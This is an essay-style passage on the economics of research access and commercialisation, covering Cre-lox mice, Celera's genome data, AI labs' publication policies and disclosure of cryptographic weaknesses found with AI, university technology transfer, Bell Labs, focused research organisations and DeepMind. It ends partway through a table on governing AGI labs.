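Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in the published version of *Of Mice and Academics*, found that easier access did not reduce the creation of new mice, even though people could earn less from making them. This suggests that easier access does not discourage academic laboratories, which made many of the mice and wanted them for their own research and for the credit of introducing them. It is weaker evidence about companies, because DuPont had already developed Cre-lox when it gave up the income from academic users. A company deciding whether to develop the next such tool might expect to have to give up that income too.

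### Short bursts of patents and steady publication

Aghion and colleagues also compared how companies and universities used the new methods. In their model, companies choose work close to a product, while university scientists can start new lines of research, so companies should lose interest in a breakthrough sooner than universities. *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (Aghion and colleagues, 2010) tested this with more than 5,000 patents that mentioned knock-out or Cre-lox methods, and with papers that cited the mouse articles.

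University and other public researchers wrote nearly all the papers, and their output stayed high for years. Companies applied for patents in what the paper calls a "gold rush". Companies and public institutions obtained about equal numbers of patents on knock-out mice until 1998, when companies moved ahead. Company patenting then fell rapidly after 2002. Cre-lox patents followed a similar pattern, but public institutions' patents declined more slowly.

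Part of the fall may come from the data, which include only patents that the US Patent Office had granted by December 2009. Some applications from the last few years were probably still pending. But this would affect universities too, so it does not explain why companies' patents fell faster. Companies may also have kept some research private, so their lack of papers does not show that they had stopped doing research. Still, the evidence suggests that a field that relied on companies to follow up a breakthrough would lose much of its exploration after the first few years.

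### The race for the human genome

In the mouse case, a company restricted tools that university scientists wanted. In the race to sequence the human genome, a company also imposed restrictions, but its entry seems to have sped up the public project.

The Human Genome Project, an international effort funded mainly by governments and charities, began in 1990 and planned to read the order of the chemical units in human DNA by 2005. From 1996 its laboratories had to post each sequence on an open website within 24 hours, partly so that nobody could patent it. In May 1998 the scientist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, that intended to sequence the whole genome within three years. The public project then brought its deadline forward to 2003 and decided to release a rough draft first. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera stopped at the draft, and the public project finished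 in April 2003.

Many observers credited Celera with the public project's faster timetable. That is plausible, because the project announced its new plan soon after Celera entered. But sequencing machines were also improving, so the project might have finished before 2005 anyway. The project also saved time by accepting a rougher result at first, much as competing laboratories did with protein structures. This did less harm than it might have, because the project later filled the gaps instead of stopping at the draft as Celera did.

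### Genes under Celera's protection

Between 2001 and 2003, Celera used contracts rather than patents to sell access to the genes that it had sequenced and the public project had not. Academic scientists could look at the data for free and publish papers based on it, but they could not redistribute it. Anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the full database, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 for each laboratory. Everyone involved knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003, but Venter said the drug companies "didn't want to wait for it."

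Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, examined how this short period of protection affected later research. Of 27,882 known genes, Celera had held 1,682, or about 6%. By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of these genes, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others.

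Celera's genes might just have been less interesting. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes first, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, and scientists had written fewer papers about Celera's genes even before anyone sequenced them. In the working paper, Williams (2010) dealt with this in three ways, including adjusting for the earlier papers on each gene and following each gene over time. The second method showed that research on a gene picked up in the first year after Celera's protection ended.

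The third and most convincing approach was to compare Celera's genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. Annual publications on the two groups soon evened out. But scientists had found fewer links between the genes released in 2003 and diseases or other traits, and the gap remained years later. The results are consistent with research on the later group staying about a year behind.

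Williams estimated the overall reduction in research and products at 20% to 30%. The mouse studies give a similar result when their increases are converted to reductions. If lifting a restriction raises research by 47%, the restriction had kept research 32% below its unrestricted level. For both kinds of mice together, the reduction is 23%.

If the research was worth doing, it is not obvious why companies did not buy licences. The timing of negotiations may be part of the reason. Suppose a company can spend 60 to develop a genetic test worth 100. If it negotiates with Celera first, the two can share the gain of 40 and both profit. If it develops the test first, the 60 is already spent and the two bargain over the whole 100. An equal split would give the company 50, a loss of 10, so a company that expects this will not develop the test. Economic theory suggests that companies should therefore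 agree on terms beforehand, but an industry study that Williams cites found that only 23% of licences in chemicals and pharmaceuticals were arranged that way. Celera also could not know what a test would cost to develop, so it might ask for too much even in an early negotiation.

Science may still have been better off with Celera than without it. If protection delayed research on each of its 1,682 genes by two years, speeding up work on all 27,882 genes by about six weeks would make up for the delay, assuming that all genes were equally valuable. Celera may well have achieved more than that. Williams makes the narrower point that once Celera had entered, a government could have paid it a lump sum to release its genes at once, giving researchers both faster sequencing and open access. But the payment would have had to be large enough to make companies like Celera willing to enter the next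 race, and that amount would have been hard to estimate in 1998.

### Why AI companies published freely

Companies working on AI published much of their best research for years, even when rivals could use it. They did this partly to recruit scientists, many of whom came from universities and valued the freedom to publish. When OpenAI's founders announced it as a non-profit in December 2015, they promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers and code.

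Papers also showed customers, investors and potential recruits that a company was ahead. Outsiders often improved what a company released. For example, a company that gives away software for building neural networks gets corrections and extensions from thousands of users, and can later hire people who already know how to use it. In the terms of the earlier example, the company's share of the benefit falls, but the chance that somebody develops the idea rises by more.

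Google published the transformer's design and gained from the many improvements that other people made to it, but OpenAI used the same design for the models behind ChatGPT, which became a serious competitor to Google's own products. Google had applied for a patent on the transformer, but this did not stop rivals from using it in the way that DuPont's patents stopped most biologists from using Cre-lox mice.

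### Why several companies now publish less

As language models began to earn money, companies had more reason to hide how they trained them. A rival with enough computers can turn a good paper into a competing product within months. In the earlier example, if this competition cuts the discoverer's share from 40 to 20, a 50% chance of further development is worth only 10, less than the 15 from keeping tight control. Publishing also brings fewer improvements from outsiders, because most of them cannot afford to train a large model. Companies that pay some researchers more than a million dollars a year depend less on publication to attract them.

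OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and training method from its March 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and could delay generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months. Meta had released many of its models for anyone to download, but its head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company would need to be careful about what it released this way. Anthropic and Google have since also withheld the size of some models.

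Some AI companies still publish research. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a paper describing the training method. This release gained the company users and a worldwide reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish a great deal, including mathematical proofs and safety research, but they tend to publish results that show what their models can do and withhold what a competitor would need to build one.

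The mouse and genome studies suggest how this might limit later research. When a company sells access to a model through the internet without releasing the model, outsiders can use it on the company's terms, much as academics used Celera's data. They can test how the model behaves, but they usually can't examine its internal workings or change how it was trained. These limits probably matter little to someone building an application, but they are a serious obstacle to someone trying to find out whether a different training method would be safer. Exploratory work of this kind expanded most when Cre-lox mice became available.

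AI secrecy differs from both cases because someone outside a frontier lab may not know that a useful training method exists, let alone when it will become public. Biologists knew about Cre-lox and what it could do, and they knew when Celera's genes would become public. Researchers who change jobs spread some knowledge of secret AI methods, and rivals rediscover some of it, but those rivals are mostly other companies with large computers. The effect of this secrecy on research is also much harder to measure, because there is no list of secret methods comparable to the list of Celera's genes.

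### Findings that may be dangerous to publish

In all these cases, wider access would have helped research, and the main argument against it was that somebody had to pay for the discovery. Wider access to some findings would also help attackers. In cryptography, which protects bank payments and private messages, criminals can use a published weakness to break a system before its users have replaced it.

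Publishing an attack on a cryptographic system can still be safe if nobody depends on the system. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks its researchers found with one of its models. One seriously weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other improved on earlier attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use at the time, so Anthropic could publish the details without putting anyone in immediate danger.

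Publication also let other people check the results. A post on a cryptography blog, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that the attack on HAWK was easy to check because it runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and anyone can see whether it recovers the secret key. The improved attack on AES was harder to check, and even a machine-checked proof would not remove the need for experts.

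The findings that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026, differed because they concerned cryptography that protects the internet today. Researchers at the two companies had separately discovered mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when.

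The companies said they test models for these abilities before release, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act. They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. Both plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

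The government may have wanted more than careful disclosure. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted them to leave any further work to a small team in close contact with it. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a similar account, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were advancing faster than expected and could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power. Officials feared that China might steal the work. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

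The NSA later disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The two positions may be closer than they sound, since an agency could ask for a pause in one narrow line of work without trying to slow AI in general. But the reports of the request relied on unnamed sources, so exactly what the agency asked for remains uncertain.

### Careful disclosure without slower research

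Shafi Goldwasser, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, argued publicly against slowing research in the field. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing a weakness in a system people are using, especially when the users need time to replace it. But she argues that cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed, so pausing the research would leave everyone less sure which systems are safe. She adds that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies.

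Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and so has a commercial interest in the subject, which the article discloses. The argument is strong even without her authority, though it does not fully resolve the worry about theft. Suppose a hostile government has a 10% chance of finding a weakness by itself within a year, and that research at an AI company adds 5 percentage points because the government might steal the result. The research also warns defenders, and it reduces the expected damage if that warning cuts the harm from an attack by more than a third.

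That seems achievable early on, when a warning can persuade banks and governments to replace a weak system. Later work on the same weakness is harder to justify, because once defenders know which systems to replace, turning a theoretical weakness into a practical attack adds little to the warning and gives thieves something more valuable to steal. A practical attack might still help convince organisations that would otherwise put off an expensive change. A sensible policy could therefore let companies keep looking for weaknesses while limiting how far they develop those weaknesses into attacks.

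Withholding the methods also prevents university cryptographers from judging how serious the weaknesses are, looking for related ones or suggesting cheaper repairs. For now they have to rely on assurances from the companies and the government that the post-quantum standards are unaffected. A company with a complete attack can prove that it has one without explaining the method, by taking a public key supplied by an outsider and returning the matching secret key. This test would not work for a weakness that makes an attack faster but still too slow to carry out. In that case the company could show the details to a few independent cryptographers who agreed to keep them private.

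The reason for secrecy should weaken as organisations replace the affected systems, much as Celera's protection ended when the public project released its genes. But Celera's customers knew roughly when to expect this, while Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date for publishing their methods. Some systems will take years to replace, and even after that, an attacker who has stored old encrypted messages could use a published method to read them.

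## From university to company, and organisations that mix the two

Universities rarely have factories, sales staff or the money for clinical trials, so most of their discoveries need a company to become products. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, the best time to hand a line of research to a company is when a manager's control becomes worth more than the extra pay researchers require to accept it. The model treats the handover as a simple sale, but in practice ideas reach companies by several routes. Many seem never to reach one, since patents cite fewer than 5% of academic papers.

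### Licences, new firms, hiring and purchase

The most formal route is a licence, which lets a company use a university's patent in return for a fee, a share of sales or both. A non-exclusive licence is open to any company that pays. Stanford University offered non-exclusive licences for a method of moving genes into bacteria, which Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had developed in 1973. By the time the patents expired in 1997, 468 companies had taken licences and the two universities had earned about $255 million.

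An exclusive licence, which goes to only one company, makes sense when a lot of expensive work remains. Suppose a company must spend 100 to turn a discovery into a drug. The drug will earn 150 if one company sells it, but only 60 each if two do. With an exclusive licence the company gains 50. Without one it loses 40 if a rival follows, so it may never start. But Cohen and Boyer's method already worked and needed no such investment, so an exclusive licence would have shut out hundreds of users for no benefit.

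Scientists can also start a firm themselves, usually with a licence from their university. Google's founders licensed their method of ranking web pages from Stanford, which owned the patent and took shares in the company as part of the payment. An existing company can instead hire the scientists, which gives it their unwritten know-how and may not require a licence. If they have already started a firm, a larger company can buy it, as Google bought Geoffrey Hinton's.

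Through licences and shares in start-ups, universities capture on average only 16% of the value they help to create, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine.

### What the Bayh-Dole Act changed

Before 1980, the American government often owned the inventions that universities made with federal money. Each agency had its own rules, and many offered only non-exclusive licences. Critics pointed out that companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the roughly 28,000 patents the government held. The figure made the old system look worse than it was, because many of those patents came from defence contractors that had chosen not to keep the commercial rights.

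The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities, other non-profit institutions and small businesses own such inventions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bayh-Dole Act*, the law was meant to use patent ownership as an incentive for companies to develop the results of public research. A 1983 presidential memorandum extended much the same treatment to large companies. A university that keeps a patent must share the royalties with the inventors and give small businesses preference when it licenses. The government can use the invention for free. It can also require the owner to license the invention to other companies if nobody is developing it, but no agency used this power in the Act's first forty years.

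Universities patented much more after 1980, and the Bayh-Dole Act was only one reason. The NIH and the National Science Foundation had already let some universities keep their patents under individual agreements, and Stanford applied for the Cohen and Boyer patent in 1974. Biotechnology was also producing many more inventions worth patenting. CSET's *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends* found that patents from federally funded research made up only about 2% of American patents issued between 1981 and 2020, with larger shares in the biosciences and defence.

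The Act also gave universities a reason to open technology transfer offices, which may sell an idea too soon in Aghion and colleagues' model.

In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed that the government take half of the royalties universities earn from federally funded research. If universities capture 16% of the value, the government would receive at most 8%. Universities would also have less reason to look for licensees. Bio.News' *Bayh-Dole at 45*, from the biotechnology industry's trade association, cites a survey in which every respondent expected the plan to reduce federal revenue, but all of them belonged to a coalition that exists to defend the Act.

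Allen (2026), in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, argues against a more ambitious idea, that the government should manage its research like a venture fund. Allen worked on the Bayh-Dole Act as a Senate staff member and is not neutral. The objection is still a good one for basic research, which a fund seeking financial returns would neglect for the reasons Arrow gave. It is weaker for companies already close to a product.

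### The same discovery made in two places

Companies use only some university research, and it is hard to tell whether they ignore the rest because it is less useful or just less visible. In *Made in academia*, Bikard (2018) separated these explanations by finding "twin" papers, which reported the same discovery at about the same time, one from a university and one from a company.

Bikard began with 42,106 articles in fifteen leading journals and looked for pairs of earlier papers that scientists always cited side by side, a sign that they gave two teams joint credit. This produced 39 discoveries, mostly in the life sciences, each made by at least one university team and one company team. In one of them, Millennium Pharmaceuticals and Rockefeller University had both traced the obesity of a strain of diabetic mice to the same mutation. Bikard then checked which papers inventors cited in 479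 later patents, excluding patents from the teams' own organisations.

When a company and a university each published a paper on the same discovery, inventors were 23% less likely to cite the university's. Out of 100 patents that draw on such a discovery, about 43 would cite both papers, 38 only the company's and 19 only the university's, giving the company paper 81 citations and the university paper 62.

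Postdoctoral researchers who read the papers without knowing where they came from found the university ones more detailed and otherwise much the same. The preference for company papers remained when Bikard excluded inventors who had ever written a paper with one of the authors, so acquaintance alone does not explain it. Even inventors at universities shared the preference. In interviews, several people said they trusted company results more. A scientist at a biotechnology firm said that academics aim to publish in a famous journal, whereas in industry "the end game is getting a drug approved", and that a false result will not survive that long.

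This distrust may be reasonable, since many attempts to repeat academic experiments have failed. Bikard does not claim that inventors should give university papers more attention. The sample is small, and it includes only discoveries that a company also published. Inventors might give even less attention to a university result that no company has repeated, which would make it harder for an academic with an unorthodox idea to get it used.

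Companies also pay more attention to academic work from commercial research hubs, as Bikard and Marx (2019) found in *Bridging Academia and Industry*. They confirmed this with 147 simultaneous discoveries, where separate teams discovered the same thing at about the same time. Discoveries from hubs are better and more applied on average, but that can't explain a difference in attention between papers on the same discovery.

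In *Revisiting the Entrepreneurial Commercialization of Academic Science*, Marx and Hsu (2022) used the same method to study which scientists start firms. Both twins came from academic teams, so the study compares universities with one another. For about 1% of the 23,851 papers, the scientists had turned the discovery into a start-up. Scientists with more venture capital nearby were more likely to do so in an ordinary comparison, but the difference disappeared when twins were compared. Places with plenty of venture capital may simply attract people whose discoveries are easier to sell.

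The people the scientists had worked with did matter. The chance of a start-up was about 4 percentage points higher if any author had previously collaborated with a "star", a scientist with an unusually strong record of starting firms, and nearly 10 points higher if one of the authors was a star. Teams that covered more scientific fields were also slightly more likely to produce a start-up. But scientists choose their collaborators, and those who already want to start a firm may seek out people who have done it. The estimates are rough because there were only 228 cases of commercialisation, but they suggest that a university would do better to introduce its scientists to experienced founders than to wait for investors to move nearby.

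### Synthetic insulin

In the 1970s people with diabetes injected insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. Cohen and Boyer's method made it possible to produce human insulin by putting a human gene into bacteria. At least three groups tried to do this. Walter Gilbert led one at Harvard, and William Rutter and Howard Goodman led another at UCSF. A third was Genentech, a company that Boyer and the young venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded in 1976.

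The university groups wanted to copy the natural gene. This would also show how the body stores and controls the instructions for insulin, which interested them at least as much as the drug. Genentech decided to build a gene from chemicals. Frederick Sanger at the University of Cambridge had worked out the order of insulin's 51 amino acids in the 1950s. These form two chains, of 21 and 30 amino acids, and three letters of DNA specify each amino acid, so chemists needed to assemble 63 letters for one chain and 90 for the other, plus start and stop signals.

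Building the gene also avoided most of the NIH's strict safety rules for experiments with human genes. The university groups faced more delays. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some of this research for several months. At UCSF, scientists copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, and had to repeat the work. In 1978 Gilbert's team took its materials to a high-security military laboratory in England to work on the human gene, but rat DNA had contaminated the samples and the team copied the rat gene again.

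Boyer persuaded Swanson that Genentech should try to make somatostatin, a hormone with only 14 amino acids, before insulin. Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura at the City of Hope, a non-profit medical centre near Los Angeles, had already asked the NIH to fund this experiment, but it had refused. Genentech paid instead, and the work took place at the City of Hope and in Boyer's laboratory. The first attempt failed, probably because the bacteria destroyed such a small protein. The failure could have ended the company, which had little money and nothing else to show investors. In 1977 the scientists succeeded by attaching somatostatin to a large bacterial protein, letting the bacteria make both together and cutting the hormone free afterwards.

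Genentech hired young scientists to work only on insulin. They used the same method to make each of insulin's two chains separately, then joined the chains in August 1978. Within days Genentech signed an agreement with Eli Lilly, the main American seller of animal insulin, which could produce the hormone in quantity and run the trials. American regulators approved the drug in 1982.

Genentech won mainly because it chose an easier problem than its rivals did. The choice was right for making insulin, but biologists learned less about genes from it. Gilbert's group went on to study how the rat insulin genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that carry no instructions for the protein. A company would have told the group to avoid that kind of side path. Building an entirely artificial gene was also too expensive at the time for a protein as long as human growth hormone, which has 191 amino acids,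 so Genentech's scientists combined a short artificial piece with a copy of the natural sequence.

University science and company development overlapped in this case. Academic laboratories did the decisive experiment on somatostatin under a company contract, after a grant panel had refused to fund it. Genentech let its scientists publish, which helped it to hire them. The professors who lost the race soon helped to found companies too, Gilbert with Biogen in 1978 and Rutter with Chiron in 1981.

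### Messenger RNA at a university

Messenger RNA carries instructions from a cell's DNA to the machinery that makes proteins. Putting artificial messenger RNA into cells could let the body make its own medicine, or make a harmless piece of a virus so that the immune system learns to recognise it. But the molecule breaks down quickly, is hard to get into cells and can cause dangerous inflammation. In the early 1990s the American companies Vical and Merck considered it for an influenza vaccine but chose DNA instead, which is more stable and was easier to manufacture.

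Katalin Karikó, a Hungarian biochemist, continued working on messenger RNA at the University of Pennsylvania, which she joined in 1989. Grant panels repeatedly rejected her applications. Her post depended on outside money, and she never had the protection of tenure. The university demoted her in 1995.

Karikó could continue because other scientists at the university gave her space and support. In the late 1990s she met Drew Weissman, an immunologist with his own grants, at a photocopier. They noticed that artificial messenger RNA activated immune cells in a dish, but that another kind of RNA, which mammals' cells alter chemically after making it, did not. So they replaced uridine, one of messenger RNA's four building blocks, with pseudouridine, a slightly rearranged version that occurs naturally. The altered RNA caused far less inflammation. *Nature* rejected the work before *Immunity* published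 it in 2005. Three years later Karikó and Weissman showed that cells also made more protein from the altered RNA.

Hardly anyone noticed the work at first. Karikó and Weissman started a small firm but could not agree with the university on a licence. In 2010 the university sold exclusive rights to the patent to a small supplier of laboratory materials in Wisconsin. Moderna and BioNTech, which later made the vaccines, had to buy sub-licences from that supplier. The Bayh-Dole Act had made the sale possible. The university would surely have asked for more if it had expected vaccines worth billions of dollars, but after years of little interest in the patent, an early offer must have looked attractive.

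### Messenger RNA in companies

Scientists from the University of Mainz started BioNTech in 2008, at first to develop cancer treatments, and the company hired Karikó in 2013. A Harvard stem-cell biologist helped found Moderna in 2010 after using altered messenger RNA in his own experiments. Both companies raised hundreds of millions of dollars before they had a product.

The companies solved problems that would not have made good academic papers, such as consistently producing large amounts of pure RNA. They also licensed or developed the tiny fat particles that carry RNA into cells, a technology that grew out of work at the University of British Columbia and several small Canadian firms. Moderna had hoped to treat diseases that need repeated doses, but repeated doses proved hard to give safely, so it moved towards vaccines, which need only one or two. At the end of 2019, after about ten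 years of work, neither company had an approved medicine. If investors had lost patience then, this line of research might have stopped for a second time.

The pandemic created a new market for the companies. The National Bureau of Economic Research paper *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* describes the vaccine as the product of years of federally funded research, but adds that federal purchase contracts were vital to the final stages. In July 2020, the United States agreed to pay Pfizer and BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if regulators authorised the vaccine. Under this kind of agreement, the government does not direct the scientists' work, and taxpayers pay nothing if the product fails.

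The BioNTech and Moderna vaccines were about 95% effective in trials. CureVac, a German company that used unaltered RNA, reported 48% efficacy for its first vaccine. The difference looks like strong evidence for Karikó and Weissman's discovery, though CureVac also used a smaller dose and tested its vaccine later, when new variants were spreading.

The University of Pennsylvania contributed the central discovery behind mRNA vaccines, then nearly lost Katalin Karikó, who made it with Drew Weissman. The freedom the university offered mattered less than Weissman's funding, which he could spend as he liked. Companies had dropped mRNA when it looked difficult and returned to it only after the university's discovery. Karikó and Weissman shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2023.

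### Bell Laboratories

These cases suggest a simpler arrangement, in which one organisation employs both scientists who choose their own problems and engineers who work towards a set goal, so ideas don't have to pass from one organisation to another. A mixed organisation of this kind combines features of a university, such as free choice of problems, with features of a company, such as central direction. The table compares three attempts.

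| | Bell Laboratories before 1984 | Focused research organisation | DeepMind before 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Managers chose the fields, and researchers many of the problems | Founders and funders agree on one goal at the start | Founders set a long-term aim, and researchers proposed many of the projects |
| Who pays | Telephone users, through regulated charges | Mostly charitable donors | Investors, then Google |
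| For how long | Decades | About five years | As long as Google was willing |

AT&T set up Bell Laboratories in 1925. AT&T's telephone companies paid a small percentage of their revenue towards research, and regulators let them include the cost in the rates they charged customers. AT&T had no serious competitor for most telephone services, so the money arrived every year whether or not the research had produced recent results.

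The monopoly also gave the company a reason to think far ahead. Its equipment had to last for decades, and a more reliable switch or amplifier saved money across the whole national network. AT&T could therefore use much of what its scientists found, which reduced the problem of weak appropriability, the difficulty a company has in profiting from its own research. Most of the staff worked on development, but a smaller research group had unusual freedom. Besides the transistor, it produced information theory, the first practical silicon solar cell and work that won a series of Nobel Prizes. A physicist with a new material could find, in the same building, a chemist to purify it and an engineer who knew what the network needed.

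The US government sued AT&T in 1949 for shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. Under the 1956 settlement, AT&T kept its monopoly but had to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents to American companies for free and stay out of most other businesses. Economists led by Martin Watzinger later found that other companies, especially young and small ones, then built on these patents more often, but not in telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled the market.

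The settlement also kept AT&T from freely selling Unix, the operating system Bell researchers wrote around 1970, as a commercial product. AT&T instead licensed it cheaply to universities, where students learned and improved it. Some of what people admire about Bell Laboratories therefore came from the government forcing AT&T to share.

Bell Labs survived the break-up of AT&T's monopoly in 1984, but AT&T now had to compete on price and could no longer charge every telephone customer for research. When AT&T split again in 1996, most of Bell Labs went to Lucent, an equipment maker. Lucent's sales collapsed a few years later, and in 2008 its successor, Alcatel-Lucent, gave up most basic physics research.

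A government could not easily recreate this funding. It would have to allow another company a protected monopoly, and customers would face high prices and slow service, as telephone users did. Google and a few other technology companies now have comparable profits, but no regulator guarantees them.

### Why other companies closed their laboratories

Other large companies withdrew from research too. In a 2020 article, the economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and their co-authors noted that in the 1960s DuPont's central laboratory published more in the leading American chemistry journal than MIT and Caltech combined. By their figures, research's share of American companies' research and development spending fell from about 30% in 1985 to under 20% in 2015.

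Fuqua School of Business' *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, an interview with Arora, gives several reasons why companies do less of their own research. When General Electric opened its laboratory in 1900, few university scientists knew anything about the materials in light bulbs, so the company had to do the science itself. After the Second World War universities grew, and companies could get much of the same knowledge from them. After the Cold War, governments cut their purchases of advanced technology. Trade also brought more competitors, who could use a company's discoveries against it. NBER's figures support this last point, showing that by 2015 rivals' patents cited a company's research at about twice the rate that its own patents did.

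On this account companies were acting sensibly, as Arora says, but their withdrawal seems to have left some discoveries without anyone to develop them. In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) found that patents had become less likely to draw on novel science, and that the drop was related to large companies' retreat from research. Start-ups had filled the gap in the life sciences and computing but not in chemicals and materials. The link between the drop and the retreat is a correlation, and companies may have left some fields because they offered less to develop.

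The difference between fields makes sense, though. A drug start-up can show investors the result of each trial, and a software start-up can show them customers within months. A start-up making carbon nanofibres may need ten years and a factory before it knows whether the material works in an aircraft or anyone will buy it. A large company can wait that long and may be its own first customer. It also needs its own scientists to judge which start-ups are worth buying. So when large companies close their laboratories, start-ups can lose buyers as well as competitors.

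### Focused research organisations

Some useful work, such as building a public map of the connections in a mouse's brain, is too large for a doctoral thesis and too unprofitable for a start-up. In 2020 two scientists, Adam Marblestone and Samuel Rodriques, proposed a new kind of body for such work, the focused research organisation. It is a temporary, usually non-profit team with one technical goal. It has a chief executive, full-time engineers and tens of millions of dollars for about five years, and it gives away most of what it makes. Convergent Research, an American non-profit, has helped start several since 2021.

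One focused research organisation develops Lean, the language in which OpenAI's AI wrote its proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and mathematicians, most of them volunteers from universities, built a large library of proofs with it. Neither group had much reason to make the program faster or write its manual, because mathematicians get little credit for such work and Microsoft had no obvious way to earn money from it. In 2023 de Moura started the organisation to do this work, with charitable funding and a five-year plan. Lean was already popular by then, so its success can't be credited to the organisation, but the case shows what such a body can add to work that universities and companies have begun.

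Researchers in this arrangement have almost no free choice of problems, because founders and donors choose the goal at the start and everyone then works on it. This suits a project like Lean, where people know what they need to build, but it would not have suited Karikó in the 1990s, who could not have listed the steps to a vaccine. A clear goal also makes failure easy to see, which protects the donor but may tempt founders to promise only what they are sure they can deliver.

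The funding is easier to repeat than Bell's because one convinced donor is enough, but only while there are rich people who like the idea. It is less clear what happens to a team's software and databases when the team reaches its fixed end date. They need care for as long as people use them, so the team has to find a university, a company or another donor to take over. Arora recommends learning from focused research organisations and names BBN, the American contractor that built the first switching computers for the forerunner of the internet. But BBN was a lasting company with many customers, and it could move its staff to the next contract. The newer organisations are too new to show whether a temporary team does better.

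### DeepMind before and after Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Hassabis and Legg had met at University College London. They thought universities gave people time for deep questions but could not assemble large teams, while start-ups had energy and focus but chased quick products. They wanted DeepMind to combine the strengths of both. It hired researchers with doctorates and let them publish, and its managers could move people onto projects that were going well. DeepMind had almost nothing to sell, and a few wealthy investors, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, funded it.

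Start-up money could not support DeepMind's research for long, because the work needed more and more computers. In 2014 Google bought the company, reportedly for more than £400 million, and for several years let it work much as before. DeepMind lost about £470 million in 2018, and the next year Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off about £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. No grant agency would have supported a single laboratory on that scale. DeepMind's methods improved Google's products and AlphaGo brought Google fame, but much of the spending was a bet on the distant future.

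AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows how well the mixture can work. University scientists had worked on the problem for fifty years. DeepMind trained the program on about 170,000 structures that they had deposited in the Protein Data Bank. Since 1994 they had also run a regular competition to predict unpublished structures. DeepMind entered in 2018 and won, but its predictions were still too rough for most uses. It then put together a larger team of biologists, physicists and machine-learning specialists, who replaced most of the design. In 2020 many of the new version's predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

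A university group could perhaps have afforded the computers, which were modest by Google's standards. Keeping so many specialists on one problem for years would have been harder. In 2021 DeepMind published its method for predicting protein structures, and it later worked with a European public institute to release predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

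DeepMind's independence depended on Google's goodwill. The founders spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure to protect it, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. After ChatGPT appeared, Google needed a competitor to it quickly. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and assigned the new group to build its Gemini models. The laboratory's stricter publishing rules came after the merger.

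Even AlphaFold became less open. By 2024 Alphabet had a drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, that could profit from it. When DeepMind described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* that May, it withheld the program's code and offered outsiders a website that limited their daily use. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter of protest. Six months later DeepMind released the code and made the trained model available to academics on request for non-commercial use.

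## Governing organisations that try to build AGI

DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for legal independence and did not get it. OpenAI and Anthropic are also working towards AGI, an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each has rules in its corporate charter that limit investors' power over it.

An organisation that tries to build AGI has to choose a direction, set a pace, let outsiders check its claims and protect staff who object. Universities and companies are good at different parts of this.

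| Task | University | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a direction | Professors try many approaches but cannot afford to train the largest models | Managers can put thousands of people on one method but have little reason to fund work that would hurt sales |
| Setting the pace | Lack of money keeps work slow, but nobody has much power to stop a project | The chief executive can order a halt at once, but customers and investors pay the company to continue |
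| Outside checking | Scientists publish their methods, so rivals can test them | Managers decide what outsiders may see |
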